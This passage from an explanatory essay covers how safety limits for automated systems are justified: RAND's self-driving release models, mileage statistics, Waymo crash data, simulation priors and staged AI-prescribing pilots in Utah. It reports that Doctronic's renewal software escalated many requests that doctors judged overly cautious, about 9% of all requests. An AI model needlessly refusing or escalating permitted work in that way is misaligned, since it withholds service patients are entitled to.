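The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known argument on the other side in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, or preventing dangers before they occur, with resilience, or noticing and recovering from them. He argued that people can anticipate only the dangers they can imagine, and that money spent on imagined dangers can't be spent on real ones. Forbidding trials until they are proved harmless also prevents the small errors from which people learn to make a technology safe. Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works well when a danger is predictable and well understood.

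His argument applies well to the ANYbotics robots, whose field tests exposed two kinds of failure that the engineers then learned to simulate. It applies less well to a fast-growing fleet, because trial and error works only if errors stay small until someone corrects them.

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US research institute, modelled road deaths under different release policies for self-driving cars. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, their 500 scenarios varied when the cars arrived, how fast people adopted them and how fast they improved. One policy allowed sales once the cars were 10% safer than the average American driver, and the others waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands”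 of lives* reports that early release could prevent thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30. It saved more lives than waiting in nearly every short-term comparison and in every long-term one. Kalra called waiting for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good" in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*.

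A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows where such a benefit comes from. Assume that 36,000 people a year die on the roads while humans do all the driving, and that after release self-driving cars take over another 5% of all miles each year. The deaths prevented in a year are then

36,000 × share of miles driven by the cars × reduction in the death rate

Early release puts cars that are 10% safer on the road in year 1, whereas waiting delays release until year 6, when the cars are 75% safer.

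| Policy and what happens | Deaths prevented in 15 years |
|---|---|
| Early release, and the cars become 75% safer in year 6 | 144,450 |
| Early release of cars that are 10% more dangerous than people until year 6, then 75% safer | 139,050 |
| Waiting until year 6 | 74,250 |
| Early release, then a ban in years 6 to 10, then a fresh start with cars that are 75% safer | 22,950 |
| Early release, and the cars never become more than 10% safer | 21,600 |

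Almost all the benefit of early release comes from the head start in adoption. The slightly safer cars prevent only 2,700 deaths in their first five years. Even cars that are more dangerous than human drivers save lives overall if they improve on schedule. This result is uncomfortable because it would justify killing more people now based on a forecast.

Waiting saves more lives than early release if the early cars stop improving or a public reaction halts them for years. Such a reaction is plausible, since Cruise lost its California permit after one crash and its handling of the aftermath. RAND found no long-term advantage to waiting in the scenarios it explored, so the dispute is largely about whether those scenarios include the ways an early release could go wrong. RAND's case also relies on cars improving sooner once they are on the road. The closer a developer can come to that pace with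 simulation and supervised driving, the fewer lives are lost by waiting. A count of total deaths also leaves out whether the people killed in the early years had agreed to the risk.

Waymo cites the RAND model on its safety page to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it also says it requires a safety case before each release.

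A badly chosen limit can itself cause harm. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a circuit breaker, an escalation threshold for a whole market. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, fell 5%, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on the first trading day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

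The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so an investor who had just seen a 5% fall had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed, before a 7% fall made selling impossible. The breaker probably sped up the falls it was meant to slow, although worries about the currency and the economy were also pushing prices down. US exchanges leave more room, with halts at 7% and 13% before they close for the day at 20%. A simulation that replayed earlier crashes would have missed the problem, because the investors in those recordings had no threshold to react to. A tester would have needed simulated traders who knew the rule and changed their behaviour because of it.

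### What service records can settle

Once a system is in use, its owner can count real failures instead of simulated ones. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles a self-driving car would have to drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Their simplest case uses the 3/n rule, with n as the number of miles driven instead of the number of simulated runs.

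US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance autonomous cars must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

That figure assumes no deaths. Under the Poisson distribution, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million.

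Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving than showing that it is no worse. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test would need about 5 billion miles, or 225 years of driving by the hundred cars, to have even a 50% chance of detecting a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers. By the same calculation, a car that is 10% safer would need about 22 billion miles. RAND's early-release policy depends on knowing that a car is 10% safer, which nobody could establish by test driving before release.

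*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and two companies, Mobileye and Volvo, based their estimates of billions of miles on the bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is sound for very small counts, since with no crashes the bell-curve formula gives an upper bound of zero on the crash rate, however short the drive. But the estimate of 275 million miles doesn't depend on the bell curve, and the estimate of 5 billion assumes about 43 deaths, which is enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

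Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common, at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Demonstrating with 95% confidence that a car's injury rate is no higher than that would take about 4 million injury-free miles.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares the number of crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

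| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain differences of this size. The 95% upper bound on a count of three serious crashes is 7.8, which would still be 87% below the human figure. But the comparison could be inaccurate. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that go unreported, a national estimate that may not fit its cities. It also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms the severity, and marks the severity as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

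The record is much less informative about deaths. At the US average rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough to compare deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. A car could prevent most minor collisions at city junctions and do less well in the rarer, faster crashes that kill people. The three serious crashes suggest that Waymo's cars do well in those too, but the analysis covers only surface streets, not freeways, where California has barred the cars.

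Waymo publishes its crash list and mileage so that others can check the results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer crashes of the kind normally reported to police. In San Francisco, the reduction in police-reportable crashes was only 35%. In Austin, where the cars had driven little, their rate of these crashes was 4% higher than human drivers' rate.

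The institute's researchers had to judge from each description whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and they kept only 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies. They also depended on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies must report their crashes but not their miles, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their cars crash. The institute's president warned that the current data collection system could not support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

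A good overall result can also hide a poorly set limit. Rear-end crashes account for 88 of Waymo's roughly 183 injury crashes. They were only 48% below the human level, compared with 96% for crashes with other vehicles at junctions. An engineer looking for an overly cautious braking or stopping threshold would start with the rear-end crashes, although an inattentive driver behind the car could also cause them.

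Waymo's figures also combine data from every version of its software. After a major update, the company can't be sure that results from earlier miles still apply, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would need 69 weeks to cover 275 million miles again.

### Using simulation as a first estimate

Service records arrive late and simulation may be wrong, but an engineer can combine them. The simulation provides a prior estimate, which is a best guess before any road data, and the road data then revise it. A simple way to do this is to treat the simulation as if it were a small amount of driving:

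estimated rate = (a + x) / (b + m)

The simulated results count as *a* crashes in *b* miles, and the road record is *x* crashes in *m* miles. In an invented example, simulation predicts 0.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An engineer who trusts the simulator fairly well might count this as one crash in 200 million miles, while one who trusts it much less might count it as 0.1 crashes in 20 million miles. The table gives both engineers' revised estimates of fatal crashes per 100 million miles, after the cars have driven 100 million miles on the road.

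| Weight of the simulation | No fatal crashes on the road | Two fatal crashes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million miles | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 20 million miles | 0.08 | 1.75 |

Putting more weight on the simulation results makes the estimate change less after a crash. If the simulator is good, this stops the engineer from overreacting to two unlucky crashes, but it also makes the engineer more likely to miss a real problem when the simulator is too optimistic.

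The weight also determines how much driving the car still has to do. With a prior worth one crash in 200 million miles, the car would need 75 million miles without a fatal crash, instead of 275 million, to put the 95% upper bound at the human rate. A company therefore has a strong incentive to overstate the weight. If it counted every simulated mile as a real one, it could simulate 275 million miles and claim to match human drivers without any road testing. The engineer should set the weight from measured differences between simulated and physical results, before the road data arrive.

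*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, makes a related criticism of RAND's mileage calculation. Its author and colleagues reworked the problem to ask how much the driving adds to the claims a developer could already make, because nobody would build such a car without taking many precautions. The author still finds the plain calculation useful as a check on overconfidence. It assumes that the car and its surroundings never change, so a claim that fails even under those ideal conditions has too little evidence.

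Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven enough miles to measure them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These simulations are useful evidence about the deaths that human drivers cause, but they can't reveal deaths that only a driverless car would cause, such as one from pulling over with a person underneath.

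The warehouse robot shows how service data can change a limit. At a stopping distance of 5 m, the simulation predicted 3 collisions per million encounters, and the owner tolerated at most 10. If the prediction is right, the robot has a 1.2% chance of 8 or more collisions in its first million encounters in service. The owner could decide beforehand to increase the stopping distance to 6 m if an eighth collision occurs in that period. If the true rate were 10 per million, this rule would trigger the change 78% of the time.

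But the robot would have hit eight people first. A better check is to compare the simulation's predictions with counts of common, harmless events, such as stops that leave less than half a metre to spare. If the simulator predicts 200 of these in the first 100,000 encounters and the robot has 400, the owner knows something is wrong, probably before anyone is hurt.

### Release in stages

In a staged release, a company puts a system into use with few users and close supervision, then loosens the supervision as results come in. This partly satisfies people on both sides of the argument, because the company sets the conditions for each stage in advance but also learns from real cases.

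Utah began such a trial on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's software is allowed to issue first prescriptions for acne to adults who have not seen a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the software chooses from treatment pathways that the company approved in advance, based on photographs of the patient's face and answers about their health. It can't prescribe tablets or treat severe acne. These operating limits keep the worst likely mistake fairly small.

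The supervision changes in three stages. For the first 100 patients, doctors approve every prescription before it goes out. The software then issues prescriptions itself, and a doctor reviews each one afterwards, until about the 500th patient. After that, a doctor checks only a sample. Accounts differ on how often these later reviews happen. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes reviews at least once a week in the second stage and a monthly 10% sample in the third, along with every case that involves a side effect or an escalation.

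Lund writes that the software can move to the next stage only if it agrees with doctors in 95% of cases, it causes no serious adverse events, and the state approves the move in writing. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

With one prescription per patient, these conditions can catch a bad system but can't certify a good one. Software with a true agreement rate of 90% would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95% in the first 100 cases, but software with a true rate of 96%, roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fall short about 21% of the time. One hundred patients are also very few for assessing serious harm. By the 3/n rule, a first stage without a serious adverse event is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and 500 patients without one are compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Most of the reassurance has to come from elsewhere, such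 as the long medical experience with acne creams and the more than 10,000 cases that the company says it tested beforehand, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

The third stage is the weakest at finding rare errors. If one prescription in 1,000 is dangerous and a doctor checks 100 a month, the sample will include a dangerous one in about one month out of ten. A doctor must also see every reported side effect, which helps catch errors that patients notice.

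The contract addresses some of the objections to experimenting on the public. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months, states that it is not an endorsement, and bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's output. It also requires the company to have enough money to run the service responsibly. This partly addresses Shavell's concern, though a patient can still recover only what the company can pay. Patients, unlike pedestrians near a test car, give informed consent.

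Utah's permission may not settle whether the software is legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She asked whether the software is a medical device that needs federal review, and whether federal law allows only human doctors to prescribe.

The stages can move slowly, as in an earlier Utah trial where software from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Under the plan described in Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, doctors check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in its first phase after seven months.

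In the first five months, the software recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed ones, 97% of all the renewal recommendations had the support of at least one doctor. The software sent the other 28% of requests to a clinician, and doctors called 31% of these escalations overly cautious. About 9% of all requests were therefore needless escalations, while about 2% were renewals that neither doctor supported. The doctors worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review.

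Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. Staged release makes this kind of correction possible because doctors are still checking each case. But a looser threshold will probably let through more renewals that no doctor would support, and the company needs fresh cases to measure how many.

Running a trial in stages doesn't guarantee that the right people have agreed to those stages. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic trial only after it had started, and in April called for its immediate suspension. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board, and board members helped develop the Nolla trial.

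### The public as test subjects

European law also leaves much of the learning until the cars are in service. EU Regulation 2022/1426 was the first European framework for approving automated driving systems. An authority can't predict how such a system will behave in traffic by inspecting its parts, so the regulation restricts where the cars may drive and requires tests of the whole car's behaviour in chosen scenarios, followed by road tests and monitoring after sale.

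In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) argues that this removes the boundary between testing and deployment. He says that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties and risks, that authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology once the cars are on the market, and that the public have become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory". The same criticism would apply to the in-service reporting in UN Regulation 185.

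A defender of the regulation can reply that nobody could resolve the uncertainties beforehand. If it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that a self-driving car is no deadlier than a human driver, an authority that insists on such proof before sale will never approve one. Kalra and Paddock drew this conclusion in 2016, when they called for rules that adapt as the technology develops. Refusing approval also leaves people exposed to drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The restrictions on where the cars may drive limit how many people a hidden fault can harm.

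This answers the complaint about uncertainty better than the one about consent. A manufacturer isn't entitled to run an experiment on any terms it likes just because the experiment is unavoidable. Medical researchers also have to test drugs on people before they know the risks, but they work under rules that road testing mostly lacks. They publish the plan before the trial, and an independent board watches the results and can stop the trial when harm passes a threshold set at the start.

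An authority could ask the same of a car manufacturer. People on the pavement still couldn't opt out, but they could find out how many crashes the authority expects, how many have happened and how many would lead it to take the cars off the road. To check this, outsiders would need to know how many miles the cars have driven, which most companies in the United States don't have to report.
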